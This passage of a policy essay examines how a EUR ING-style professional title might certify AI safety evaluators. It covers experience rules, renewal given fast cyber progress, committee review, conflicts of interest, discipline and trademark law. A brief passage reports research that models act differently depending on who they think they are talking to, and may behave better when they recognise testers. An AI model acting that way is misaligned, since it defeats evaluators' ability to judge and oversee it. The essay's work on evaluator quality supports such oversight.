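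Alternatively, candidates could carry out a short evaluation of an openly available model while assessors watched. Candidates would not need any company's permission, and the assessors could see how they responded when something went wrong. The exercise would not show how candidates deal with a developer's staff over several weeks, so a confidential statement from a supervisor would still be useful.

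In Britain, self-employed engineers' letters should come from recent clients. This rule would cause particular trouble for independent evaluators, whose clients may well be the developers whose models they have tested. An evaluator who had written a damaging report would then have to ask the same company for a letter. A scheme for evaluators should accept evidence from someone else, such as another member of the audit team.

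### Three invented candidates

Suppose three people apply to a committee that uses the EUR ING table. All three belong to a national engineering association, as the SPEC requires, and have the necessary letters.

Ines has a master's degree in computer science, a PhD in machine learning and two years of experience at a non-profit evaluator. Her doctorate also counts as research experience, so she comfortably meets the table's requirement of two to five years of experience after a master's degree.

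Callum has no degree. He taught himself to break into computer networks and has worked as a red-teamer for eight years. That falls within the seven to ten years of the career-learning route, so he has a good chance if the committee accepts his work as engineering and his short written answers are convincing. Under the 2013 rules he would have had to wait another seven years. In some countries he still could not apply, because national regulations exclude people without a formal engineering education.

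Ruth has an accountancy degree and has audited company accounts for ten years. She fails the EUR ING requirements because her degree contains hardly any engineering, and Engineers Europe counts financial or legal work as engineering experience only alongside the solution of technical problems. If a committee for AI evaluators decided that financial auditing was relevant experience, her ten years would put her at the top of the range. The outcome depends almost entirely on how the committee interprets "relevant".

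Suppose all three receive the same evaluation report, with three flaws. The report concludes that a new model is better at hacking than an old one because the new model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the old one in 3 of 10, a gap that luck could easily produce. The test network is also misconfigured, which makes the attack easier than it should be. The evaluator who signed the report had earlier helped the developer prepare for the same test.

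Ines is likely to question the statistics, and Callum would probably find the misconfiguration. Ruth should notice the conflict of interest, since anyone in her profession knows the line between helping a client prepare for an audit and carrying out the audit. Each could easily miss the other two flaws. The example is contrived, and plenty of people with doctorates misread small samples. But a client couldn't tell from the table which flaw a successful candidate was likely to catch, and the table excludes Ruth, the only one of the three trained to look for a conflict of interest.

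Years of experience can also mislead. Callum has been a red-teamer since 2018, but AI agents that can attack networks are much newer. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks two years earlier. Most of Callum's experience must therefore be with human attackers and ordinary software. AISI was founded only in 2023, so even its longest-serving staff could not reach the seven-to-ten-year range through work there alone.

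The table would still be a reasonable first filter, because it would keep out a new graduate who had never tested anything, and would do so with little effort. To find out who was good at the work, a committee would have to add something like the flawed report or a supervisor's account of real evaluations.

### Whether five years is too long

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that test environments without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

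By May a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI's shorter cyber tasks were also becoming too easy. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newest models succeeded nearly every time on the longest of them. The institute built harder ranges, but by December models had solved the hardest, Zero Energy. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Constantin.

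All this took about eight months. An evaluator who had qualified in March and then stopped paying attention would have been badly out of date by Christmas, with more than four years left on a EUR ING certificate. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. The future pace is uncertain, and AISI does not treat this estimate as a forecast, but if the trend continued for five years, the tasks would be about 7,000 times as long. At the rate AISI had estimated the previous November, a doubling every eight months, they would still be about 180 times as long. Nobody could write a syllabus today that covered the methods needed to test such models.

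Cyber tests may make the whole field seem to change faster than it does, because they are among the easiest evaluations to score and progress in cyber has been exceptionally quick. A test for deception might stay useful for longer, but it would be harder to tell when it had stopped working.

EUR ING's requirement of 100 hours of learning over five years, or 20 hours a year, would do little to help. In its tutorial, Engineers Europe estimates that engineers spend about 160 hours a year educating themselves at work, eight times the minimum. Since learning during routine work counts, practising evaluators could meet the requirement with almost no extra effort. The rule would mainly affect people who had left the field but kept the title.

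The best argument for a long certificate is that method, statistics and good conduct go out of date much more slowly than tools do. For example, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older version in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test, a method for small samples that dates from the 1930s, shows that a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally capable. An evaluator who learned the test forty years ago would have been right to question whether these scores alone showed that the newer version was stronger. AISI had other evidence that it was, including its success on Cooling Tower.

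Knowledge of experimental design also stays useful for a long time. In August Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. Its researchers varied the identity they presented to the model and kept the underlying tasks the same, as an experimenter in almost any field would have done. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they matter to evaluators because a model that recognises its testers may behave better during a test than afterwards.

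The same research also shows why old skills are not enough. Older models' written reasoning sometimes revealed that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. An evaluator who was excellent at statistics but unaware of this change might read a page of reasoning, find no sign of recognition and wrongly conclude that there had been none. Standards of conduct have changed too. The duty not to harm bystanders is very old, but until the summer of 2026 a careful evaluator could think it acceptable to give a hacking agent internet access with fairly loose controls.

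It would therefore be sensible to assess lasting skills separately from recent experience. A committee could assess statistics, experimental design and conduct once, with a light check every five years. ICAEW goes further and lets its Audit Qualification stand indefinitely. The public register would show when each holder last completed a supervised evaluation, and of what kind. EUR ING has a small precedent for this. When the European committee accepts another professional registration as proof of experience, the SPEC suggests that the certificate should be no more than a year old. A year may be about right for frontier evaluators too, at least in cyber work. If the register showed that a holder had last tested a model eighteen months ago, clients could ask why. There might be a good reason, such as parental leave, time spent in research, or a developer that had stopped inviting a critical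 evaluator back.

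## Two-tier peer review, complaints and removal

When an engineer applies for EUR ING, the national committee mainly checks that the evidence is true, and the European committee decides whether it is enough. After that, neither committee has to review the engineer again until renewal, unless somebody complains.

### From filing to decision

A Chartered Engineer in the UK applies for the title on the Engineers Europe website, submitting degree certificates and employers' letters. The Engineering Council checks that the application is complete, collects the fee and passes the application to the European committee. According to the Engineering Council's *EUR ING Registration*, the fee is £245 and the assessment may take up to six months, or longer if the committee wants more information.

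The general procedure has an extra step, in which the national association formally verifies the documents before the national committee examines them, according to Engineers Europe's *Approval Procedure, EUR ING Documents and Costs*. Only applications that the national committee approves go on to the European committee. The federation's member in each country nominates the national committee's members, who represent engineering associations, industry and education, according to Engineers Europe's *National Monitoring Committees*.

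Under the terms of reference that Engineers Europe (2022) adopted, the European committee ideally has fifteen members, five from each of three regional groups. National associations propose candidates, the sitting committee makes a recommendation, and the federation's board appoints members for three years, renewable once. Members work "in an independent capacity", although under Engineers Europe's *By-Laws* (2024) the national associations pay their travel costs. The three groups cover 33 countries, so at least 18 have nobody on a fifteen-member committee, which makes it harder for members to favour compatriots.

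The committee normally meets at least four times a year, and Engineers Europe's calendar lists a two-day meeting in Antwerp for 30 November and 1 December 2026. At the register's past growth of about 650 names a year, four two-day meetings would allow about six minutes per application, even if the committee did nothing else. Members can read files between meetings, and there may be fewer applications now. But they could hardly investigate every applicant afresh and probably rely heavily on the national committees.

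The European committee accepts registrations from five countries as proof of enough experience:

- Britain: Chartered or Incorporated Engineer
- Ireland: Chartered or Associate Engineer
- The Netherlands: Chartered or Incorporated Engineer
- Switzerland: registration at level A, B or C
- Austria: the title Ingenieur

In the first four of these countries, an organisation involved in registration is also the contact for the national committee. The Engineering Council, for example, keeps the British register of Chartered Engineers and also checks British applications for EUR ING. This saves work, but the Council is unlikely to find a mistake in its register by consulting it again. For the engineer in Leeds, the European committee is the first body outside the British system to look at the evidence.

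FEANI's 2013 rules allowed a refused applicant to appeal. The European committee returned the application with reasons, and the applicant had one month to write to FEANI's board, whose decision was final.

The European committee also monitors the national ones. Every five years, two or three of its members evaluate a country's engineering education and its national committee's procedures. According to Engineers Europe's tutorial, their report describes how the country assures the quality of its degrees and how the national committee updates the federation's database of programmes, and ends with a recommendation. The reviewers visit only in exceptional cases, and the national association must then pay their expenses. The tutorial does not ask them to reassess past applicants. They could therefore detect a disorganised committee more easily than a well-organised one that passes too many people.

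### What a second committee can catch

A committee that sees applications from all over Europe can notice when one country accepts weaker evidence than the others. It can also refuse a well-connected applicant whom colleagues at home did not want to offend. Engineers Europe lets engineers apply through the country where they live, the one where they first studied engineering or their native country, so a few could choose the most lenient of three committees. A common final decision gives them less reason to do so. National committees may also be more careful if they know someone else will read the file.

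The European committee mostly sees what the national committee saw. If an employer's letter gives the right dates but omits a record of careless work, the European committee will probably believe it too.

Suppose 100 weak candidates and 100 good ones apply, and each committee passes 20% of the weak candidates and 90% of the good ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured how often these committees make mistakes.

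Suppose the national committee passes 20 weak candidates. If the two committees' errors are independent, the European committee catches 80% of them, and 4 receive the title. If half of the 20 have faults that do not show in the file, the European committee passes all 10 of those and catches 80% of the other 10, so 12 weak candidates receive the title.

| Illustrative case | Weak candidates who pass, of 100 | Good candidates who pass, of 100 | Weak share of title holders |
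|---|---|---|---|
| National committee alone | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| Both committees, independent errors | 4 | 81 | 5% |
| Both committees, half of the first one's mistakes invisible in the file | 12 | 81 | 13% |

Hidden faults can have this effect even if they are uncommon. If 10 of the 100 weak candidates have them, all 10 get past the national committee, and it only has to miss 10 of the other 90 for the total to reach the same 20. Half of the weak candidates who reach the European committee then have hidden faults, compared with a tenth of the original 100, because the national committee has removed most of those with visible faults.

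The second review also turns away good candidates. With independent errors, it rejects 16 weak candidates and 9 good ones. With hidden faults, it rejects only 8 weak candidates and still rejects 9 good ones. Most engineers can work without EUR ING, so a wrong refusal does them little harm. AI evaluation has far fewer experts, and if clients began to insist on a title, it would not be worth losing nine good evaluators to exclude eight weak ones.

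The simplest improvement would be to give the second committee different evidence. It could watch a candidate look for the flaws in a test, or call a supervisor the candidate did not choose. If this let the committee catch 80% of the weak candidates who reached it, the number getting through would fall from 12 back to 4.

### National committees for AI evaluation

Few countries could staff a national committee for AI evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the first AI safety institutes concentrated permanent evaluation capacity in a few high-income countries. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but on the public record it has no dedicated computing power. Evaluators in countries without a committee would probably have to apply through another country's.

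In Britain, BCS and AISI are the obvious candidates. AISI has people who can judge a difficult cyber or biology evaluation, but it would also employ many of the applicants. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a body that approves evaluation organisations should not carry out evaluations itself, because of the conflict of interest. The argument seems at least as strong for certifying individuals. AISI could instead lend assessors to a committee run by BCS or another body.

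American legislators have focused on organisations. Under a new California law, a state agency will designate verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a similar job for frontier models. Neither job involves reviewing an individual's career, so an American committee for evaluators might have to be private. Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering and computing degrees in the United States through peer review and has published criteria and a formal appeals procedure.

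A committee for AI evaluators should not reserve seats for industry as the engineers' national committees do. A construction company's representative can usually judge an engineer without choosing the person who will inspect the company. In frontier AI, the industry consists largely of developers, who would be helping to select their own evaluators. Banks, hospitals and insurers that depend on AI could take the seats instead, although their representatives would probably know less about evaluation.

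Countries may also be the wrong way to divide the work. A national committee helps engineers because it knows the country's degrees and employers. But evaluators in London and San Francisco test many of the same models, so a British cyber specialist might get a better assessment from an American cyber specialist than from a British biologist. International panels for each specialty could do the first review. National bodies would still be useful for security vetting, because some evaluators handle information that governments will not share abroad.

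If there were national committees, an international one could stop a government from approving only evaluators friendly to its own AI companies. No existing body clearly fits that role. Engineers Europe was planning an AI working group in 2024, but its European committee's expertise is in engineering education and careers. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose might do better, because several governments would have the power to appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing.

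Hidden faults would be a severe problem for the international committee, because a government institute might describe secret work in a single paragraph. If 16 of the 20 weak candidates in the earlier example had faults that did not show in the file, about 17 would still receive the title. Re-reading every file would then achieve very little. The committee could do more by reassessing a small sample of successful candidates from each country in person. If 12% of a country's title holders were weak, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. The assessors would still have to recognise that person as weak, and some countries might not have 20 holders to sample.

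### Who assesses the first assessors

Engineers Europe could build its committees from associations whose members already had recognised qualifications. Kalkar and colleagues point out that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, so somebody would have to choose the first assessors before anyone held the title.

The quickest way to form the first committee would be to appoint well-known evaluators. Many would probably be excellent, but they might favour candidates who use their methods and share their views. The rule that lets the sitting European committee recommend new members would make this worse, since a founding group with one view of AI risk could keep recommending people who agreed with it.

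Alternatively, the founders could include experts from older fields. A statistician can tell whether ten runs support a conclusion, and an experienced network tester can judge a cyber range. But they might not notice when a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, so the panel would also need people who have worked with frontier models.

A practical test would give the founders some authority that did not depend on reputation. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, where analysts work on cases with known answers. Where possible, organisers would include simulated cases in routine work without telling the evaluators. For the founding panel, the organisers could plant flaws in several evaluation reports and publish how many each prospective assessor found. This would test only for known kinds of flaw, so an assessor with a perfect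 score might still miss a new kind of deception, but outsiders would have some independent evidence of the panel's ability.

The founders' own titles should be provisional. After two or three years they could go through the ordinary assessment, with assessors they had not admitted. Some senior people would probably refuse to take a test that junior colleagues had written, and losing them would hurt the scheme. But if the founders never had to meet their own standard, later applicants would have good reason to resent it.

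### Assessors who know the candidates

No headcount of frontier AI evaluators appears to exist, and the nearest published figure counts evaluations rather than people. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. The developers' own evaluations made up 68%, which leaves about 166 others, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and developers fund some of them. One evaluation could involve a single researcher or twenty, so the number of people is uncertain, but clearly few organisations could supply outside assessors.

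They also have many connections. METR lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. The *Support us* page of the research group Epoch AI lists work in 2026 for both Google DeepMind and the AI Office. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, reported in 2025 that the British and American institutes had tested new models with benchmarks it had funded. None of this is improper, but if a METR researcher applied for the title, it would be hard to find a knowledgeable assessor who had never worked with METR, competed with it or shared a funder.

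These ties could make assessors too harsh as well as too kind. An assessor from a rival organization might want to keep METR's researchers off an audit. An assessor might also hesitate to approve someone who had embarrassed a developer, because outside evaluators depend on developers for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

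Friendly assessors can also miss things unintentionally. Kalkar and colleagues report concerns that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and ideas about AI risk, which could create a "monoculture". A committee whose members all trained in the same few places might agree easily and overlook the same mistake.

The usual remedy is recusal, where an assessor with a personal interest takes no part in the decision. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that evaluators have already proposed recusal rules for evaluations themselves. In a small field, recusal can leave nobody qualified to decide. Suppose a panel has three biology specialists, each with a 50% chance of a disqualifying tie to any given candidate. If the ties are independent, one candidate in eight has no eligible specialist. In practice the share would probably be higher, because people who work together tend to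 know the same candidates.

The rules should exclude an assessor who shares a current or recent employer with the candidate, has collaborated closely with them or has a financial interest in the outcome. A common funder should usually require only disclosure, because excluding everyone who had received money from the largest funders might empty the panel. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for audits, in which people who had recently left an AI company could do narrow technical work but not lead the audit, and any exception to the normal rules would need a public justification. A certification panel could let a conflicted specialist answer written questions about a candidate's methods but not vote.

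The panel could also bring in assessors from abroad or from neighbouring fields. Foreign assessors might lack the necessary security clearance, and those from other fields would need time to learn how frontier tests work. Removing names from applications would be easier, but in such a small field an assessor could often recognise a candidate from the description of a single evaluation. A waiting period for people who had left a developer would exclude some of the assessors who best understood current models.

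The scheme could at least measure favouritism by having a second panel judge a sample of the same applications. If applicants from one organisation did much better when their former colleagues were on the panel, that would be evidence of favouritism. The second reviews would take a lot of assessors' time, and a small scheme might need years to collect enough cases.

### Complaints about a EUR ING

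Under Engineers Europe's definition, a complaint can concern unethical or unprofessional conduct, failure to keep up CPD, or unpaid fees. Holders must follow the federation's code of conduct and remain members of their national organisation, so anyone expelled by that organisation should also lose the title.

The secretary general first checks whether the engineer has a national registration such as Chartered Engineer. If so, the national body can take disciplinary action. Otherwise, the secretary general sends the complaint to the national committee and the chair of the European committee, tells the engineer about the complaint, and asks for a written reply. The national committee's disciplinary measures then apply, and the federation's secretariat makes the final decision if necessary.

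The engineer receives a copy of the secretary general's answer to the complainant but not the complaint. This may protect the complainant, but the engineer must find it difficult to reply to an accusation they have not read. The procedure, which is only a recommendation, also sets no deadline, lists no penalties and does not mention a hearing or publication of the outcome.

Leaving discipline to national bodies makes sense when they have investigators and established rules. It works less well if the national committee has little experience of discipline, or if the engineer did the work abroad. In Britain, the Engineering Council would also have to handle complaints about engineers whose applications it had checked. It has the records to do so, but it might be reluctant to admit a mistake.

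AI evaluators mostly lack a national professional body that could discipline them. A scheme that copied the EUR ING procedure would have nowhere to send complaints, so it would need its own investigators, rules of evidence and appeals. It would also need money for lawyers, because an evaluator who lost the title could sue.

For comparison, CIO Dive reported that California's governor had signed a law in September 2026 creating a registry of AI auditors. Under the version of the bill summarised by CalMatters, a state agency may investigate auditors, and a violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General. A private title committee could ask an evaluator for documents, but it could not force an AI company to hand over its logs.

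### What would cost an AI evaluator the title

An evaluator should lose the title for inventing results, hiding shares in the company under test, leaking confidential model information or deliberately rewriting a conclusion to please the client. An evaluator who ignored an agreed safety limit and let an AI agent attack outsiders should probably lose it too, even if nobody intended harm.

Honest mistakes need different treatment. The team behind AISI's Zero Energy range disclosed an error in its set-up, so readers could take it into account. If such an admission put titles at risk, others would be tempted to keep quiet. An evaluator who keeps making the same mistake might have to work under supervision for a time, and should lose the title only if that failed. The committee would need to publish this distinction before the first case, or people would suspect it of inventing the rules to suit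 the accused.

Most of these offences would be hard to discover. A dangerous bridge may visibly crack, but a weak test for deception can produce a clean result and leave no visible trace. Even if the model later deceives someone, the evaluator may have done good work and been unlucky.

Developers are well placed to notice a bad evaluation because they have the logs and know the model. They would have strong reason to report an evaluator who leaked secrets or wrongly called a model dangerous, but much less reason to report one who wrongly called it safe. If most complaints came from developers, the committee would tend to punish evaluators who were too harsh and miss those who were too lenient. The committee should therefore accept complaints from anyone, record who made them and check whether critical evaluators receive a disproportionate share.

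Colleagues would be better witnesses to leniency. They might know that the team had stopped testing early or removed a damaging paragraph. But reporting it would risk their jobs and, in a small field, perhaps their next ones. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, a 2025 version of the state's registry bill included a way to report misconduct and barred auditors from silencing or punishing employees who disclosed violations. A voluntary title could require similar conduct from holders who manage others. The title's committee could then remove the title from a manager who retaliated, but it could not reinstate the employee.

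Another evaluator might expose a false result by repeating the test, but would need access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn or updated. The rules could require title holders to keep their transcripts, settings and drafts for several years, so that an investigator could at least reconstruct their work. The records would often have to stay at the company for confidentiality, so the committee would need a contract letting its investigator read them there. Random inspections of finished audits could find unreported problems, but they would need the same access.

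Some complaints don't need an AI expert to judge them. A retired judge or an accountant could decide whether an evaluator had hidden shareholdings or altered a report, which would avoid some of the conflicts of interest among specialists. A lay panel would find it harder to decide whether an evaluator had designed a deception test carelessly. It would need expert witnesses, who might well know the accused.

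When the committee removes someone, the public register should keep the name, with the date and reason for removal. If the committee deleted the entry, a client could not tell an evaluator who had lost the title for falsifying results from one who had never applied.

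## What protects the name of a title: trademark, charter or statute

After a committee removes an evaluator from its register, the evaluator may keep using the title. Whether anyone can stop them depends on what protects the name. EUR ING is a "Registered trademark", according to Engineers Europe's tutorial. The tutorial also points the organisation's committees to an EU database where they can check which countries protect engineering titles by law. They need to check because a trademark does not override those laws.

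### The Commission's answer of 1994

No European directive exempts EUR ING holders from further examination when they move to another country, although descriptions of the title sometimes claim that one does. The claim seems to go back to the European Commission's March 1994 answer to Christian Rovsing, which gave only the Commission's opinion about how national authorities ought to treat the title.

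The Commission praised the register as "an excellent example of self-regulation", but based its legal reasoning mainly on the engineer's experience. EU judges had already ruled, in a case brought by a Greek lawyer who wanted to practise in Germany, that a country must take account of the qualifications and experience a professional already has. The EUR ING title shows that other engineers have checked this experience, so the Commission thought holders should "not normally" need a further test. The title was not a "diploma" under the directive, but it might help national authorities consider requests for recognition.

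An authority could still require a test if it saw a good reason. An engineer challenging that decision would have had to rely on their diploma and experience, with the title as supporting evidence.

Engineers Europe's website quotes the Commission's answer at length but leaves out the sentence about diplomas, without an ellipsis. It also reports that the Commission recognised the register and certificate as "valuable tools" for recognising national diplomas, a phrase that does not appear in the answer. The Engineering Council repeats the phrase to British applicants. The Commission's answer was favourable, so the quotation is not wildly misleading, but it omits the sentence from which an engineer would learn that the title has no legal status of its own.

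The answer is also a 32-year-old opinion on a repealed directive. Directive 2005/36/EC has governed the recognition of professional qualifications since 2007. The argument about experience probably still holds, because it came from the court and not from the old directive.

An official body could endorse a title for AI evaluators in much the same way. The endorsement might persuade an official who was free to decide either way, but it would not oblige anyone to accept the title.

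### Germany and Britain

In Germany, the law has protected the word "Ingenieur" since 1970. Each federal state has its own act, and people who qualified abroad need formal approval before they may use the word. *Use of the Ingenieur Title in Germany*, advice from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers dating from the 2020 Brexit transition, puts the process at about six months and €350. Approval in one state is valid in all of them.

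Holding EUR ING does not exempt an engineer from the German state laws on the title Ingenieur. The German engineers' association VDI told IMechE that obtaining EUR ING abroad gives no automatic right to call oneself an Ingenieur. The DVT, an umbrella body for German technical societies, went further and said that only people recognised under the state laws may use EUR ING in Germany. IMechE takes this to mean that a British holder must gain recognition as an Ingenieur before putting EUR ING in front of their name. This is a British body's reading of German advice, and no court ruling appears to have tested it. If it is right, engineers who move to Germany may not use EUR ING until a German authority has approved them by another route, even though the title was designed for engineers who move between countries.

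The practical harm is probably small. IMechE says that most German employers do not care whether a foreign engineer has the right to use the word, and that most of its members in Germany either have that right already or do not need it.

Britain is more welcoming to EUR ING and lets anyone use the word "engineer". The Engineering Council's *FAQs* describe any attempt to regulate such a common word as "totally impractical". The Council instead protects narrower titles, above all Chartered Engineer, through its royal charter, a formal grant from the Crown that sets up an institution and defines its powers. It takes people to court for using these titles without permission.

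EUR ING has official but mostly ceremonial approval in Britain. The Privy Council, which advises the monarch on matters including charters, has approved its use before a name. HM Passport Office's staff guidance, *Titles (accessible)* (2025), also allows "Eur Ing" in engineers' passports, as one of three exceptions to a ban on recording academic or professional qualifications. The other two are for members of the legal profession and King's Counsel.

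The rules for checking make this recognition weaker than it sounds. Passport staff must not ask for evidence of a professional title or look it up, because it is not part of the holder's identity and does not go on the page with their personal details. If they treat EUR ING the same way, a dishonest applicant could get it into a passport just by asking. The register is a much better way for a client to check the title.

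### Attempts to write the standard into EU law

The European Commission once tried to give the EUR ING model legal force. Its draft of what became the 2005 directive included a "common platform" for each profession, a set of minimum requirements that would have let anyone who met them work in another member state without further training or tests. Process Engineering's *Qualified response* (2004) reported that the Commission had modelled the idea on the EUR ING register and that its proposals had been rejected.

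The Engineering Council told the magazine that the plan had revived "old anxieties" in some Mediterranean countries, particularly Italy, which had never really accepted the register's approach. Members of the European Parliament then proposed amendments that would have put British engineers at a disadvantage, because British degrees are short and much of the training takes place at work. Parliament rejected the amendments by more than two to one. The Council was defending its own members, so its account of Italian motives may be unfair, but the dispute was over the same differences in training that EUR ING was supposed to make manageable. A voluntary register can tolerate such differences, but a country has a much stronger reason to object to how other countries train people once a common standard obliges it to admit them.

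The idea survived after 2004 in a weaker form. The final directive allowed common platforms, but no profession ever obtained one, and a 2013 revision replaced them with "common training frameworks". The European Commission's *Common Training Frameworks* (2015) defines such a framework as a common set of the minimum knowledge, skills and competences needed for a profession. People who meet it would be recognised automatically across the participating countries, as architects and doctors already are.

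Engineers tried to get a common training framework. The Commission paid the European Council of Engineers Chambers (ECEC) to develop proposals covering all engineers. According to CESAER (2017), an association of universities of science and technology, the project team recommended starting with civil engineers in a limited number of countries and continuing to work towards something broader. The Spanish MEP López-Istúriz White (2018), in *Common Training Principles for Engineers (CTP)*, asked whether the Commission intended to use the new powers. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, noted that there was still no common training framework.

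ECEC and the European Council of Civil Engineers (ECCE) renewed the campaign in 2026. Their *Common Training Framework for Civil Engineers* (2026) argues that architects have had automatic recognition for decades, even though their training also varies between countries. They accept that engineering as a whole is too diverse for a single framework, but add that success in one branch would make agreement in others easier.

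Their draft framework requires at least five years of study, or 300 credits, and work experience cannot replace study. EUR ING is open to people with three-year degrees, and to some with no qualifying degree, if they have enough experience. A civil engineer with a three-year degree and seven years of good work could hold EUR ING and still fall outside the framework. That engineer could still use the ordinary procedure, so would be no worse off than now.

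The law may change again soon. EPRS's *Skills portability initiative* (2026) describes a Commission assessment from February 2026, which found that recognition was slow and complex and that countries made limited use of the existing tools for simplifying it. In a public consultation, 67% of respondents called the procedures too long and expensive. This figure probably overstates how common the problem is, because people who answer such consultations have often had trouble with the system. In September the Commission adopted the proposals described in its *Fair Labour Mobility Package*, which are not yet law. They include an amending directive on professional qualifications, and EUbusiness' *EU pushes simpler rules, effective enforcement for fair labour mobility* (2026) puts easier recognition in regulated professions at three years from adoption. In November a Spanish ministry was preparing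 to collect comments on the reform, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa simplificará el reconocimiento de las cualificaciones para facilitar la movilidad laboral* (2026).

AI evaluators could not use this route at present. A common training framework can be set up only if at least a third of member states (nine of the 27) regulate the profession or the training that leads to it, and no member state appears to regulate AI safety evaluators. Without regulation, evaluators also have little need of the route. A French evaluator can work in Dublin without asking an Irish authority to recognise their qualifications, so a European title could not spare them a test. It would have to be useful for some other reason, such as helping the Irish client judge the evaluator's ability.

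### What the owner of a mark can stop

A trademark lets its owner stop other people from using the same name in business, or one similar enough to confuse customers. If an engineer printed EUR ING on a business card without holding the title, Engineers Europe could demand that they stop and could sue if they refused, but it could not stop them from working as an engineer. It would also struggle to stop a Portuguese engineer from using the words "European engineer", because they simply describe several million people.

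Trademark offices usually refuse to register words that merely describe a service, unless the public has come to associate them with one supplier. A body that tried to register "AI safety evaluator" as a trademark would probably fail. An invented name or abbreviation would be easier to protect, although clients would not at first know what it meant.

Many countries also have certification marks, a special kind of trademark whose owner sets a standard and lets others use the mark if they meet it. The owner of an ordinary trademark typically uses it on its own products. In the EU and Britain, the owner of a certification mark must file the rules for using it and may not be in the business of supplying the services it certifies. American law has a similar ban, and also lets someone ask for the mark to be cancelled if the owner fails to control its use or refuses to certify people who meet the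 standard.

These conditions would suit AI evaluation quite well. Irregular sells evaluations, so it could not also own a certification mark for evaluators' services. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar separation between approving evaluators and doing evaluations. The American rule on refusals would give a rejected candidate with unpopular views about AI risk some legal leverage against a founding committee that favoured its friends. The rule would work better if the standard were fairly specific, since a committee can always claim that a candidate has failed to show "good judgement".

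One American case shows how far a certification mark can protect a title. ISC2, an association of security professionals, owns the mark CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional). From 2010 a training company called Security University advertised one of its instructors as a "Master CISSP". The instructor was a CISSP, but ISC2 awarded no "Master" grade. ISC2 sued, and a district court ruled for the training company.

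In 2016 a federal appeals court revived ISC2's trademark claims against Security University. It held that infringement can involve confusion about endorsement as well as source, since customers might wrongly believe that ISC2 had endorsed or approved the "Master" title. A person who holds a genuine certificate can therefore still infringe the mark by embellishing it. The court did not decide whether Security University had infringed and returned that question to the lower court.

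The same principle could help a body that certifies AI evaluators. If a holder with an endorsement in biosecurity advertised as a "master" evaluator in every field, the body might have a case. But it would have to notice the advertisement and pay for the lawsuit. ISC2 was still arguing over two words six years after they first appeared, and a new body with a few hundred members might not be able to afford such a long dispute.

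### American limits on title laws

A government that reserves a title restricts what people may say about themselves. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits such restrictions.

Gary Peel, an Illinois lawyer, truthfully stated on his letterhead that the National Board of Trial Advocacy, a private body, had certified him as a civil trial specialist. The board required experience as lead counsel in trials, continuing education and a day-long exam, and its certificates lapsed after five years unless the lawyer qualified again. Illinois still censured him under a rule that barred lawyers from calling themselves certified or specialists.

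The Supreme Court ruled for Peel by five votes to four in *Peel v. Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission of Illinois* (1990). The majority did not agree on a single opinion, but all five justices thought Illinois could not ban the statement outright. A state worried about confusion could require a disclaimer or screen the bodies that issued certificates. The leading opinion also warned that a true claim of certification could mislead if the issuer had not inquired into the person's fitness or had sold certificates indiscriminately.

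The decision helps a private evaluator title, because an American state would probably struggle to stop holders from truthfully advertising a serious certificate, even if the state preferred its own credential. But it also protects graduates of competing programmes. BABL AI's graduates, for example, could keep advertising their certificates even if a new committee disliked the course.

A later case concerned the ordinary job title "engineer". Mats Järlström, who had studied electrical engineering in Sweden, became interested in the timing of yellow traffic lights after a red-light camera caught his wife's car in Oregon. He developed an argument that the standard formula was wrong, and called himself an engineer when he wrote to officials about it. The state's engineering board fined him $500 for practising engineering without registration.

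In *Järlström v. Aldridge* (2018), a federal court in Oregon ruled that Järlström could call himself an engineer. The judge found that "engineer" on its own had too many ordinary meanings to imply a state licence, and removed the word from the law that reserved engineering titles. Oregon could still reserve "professional engineer", which does suggest a licence.

"Evaluator" is at least as broad as "engineer". Teachers, property assessors and film critics all evaluate things, and plenty of people test AI models as a hobby. An American state that reserved "AI evaluator" would invite a similar challenge. "Licensed AI safety evaluator" would be much easier to defend, because anyone using it without a licence would be making a false statement. One district court's ruling doesn't bind the rest of the country, but the reasoning fits what the Engineering Council concluded in Britain without any constitutional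 argument. The Council also notes that laws protecting engineering titles in places such as Alberta and Queensland don't cover everything, and that courts don't always support them.

### A "certified AI safety evaluator" without the title

Dana has tested a few chatbots for small companies. She has never applied for any professional title, but her website calls her a "certified AI safety evaluator". The table shows what would happen under four kinds of protection, with invented names for the titles.

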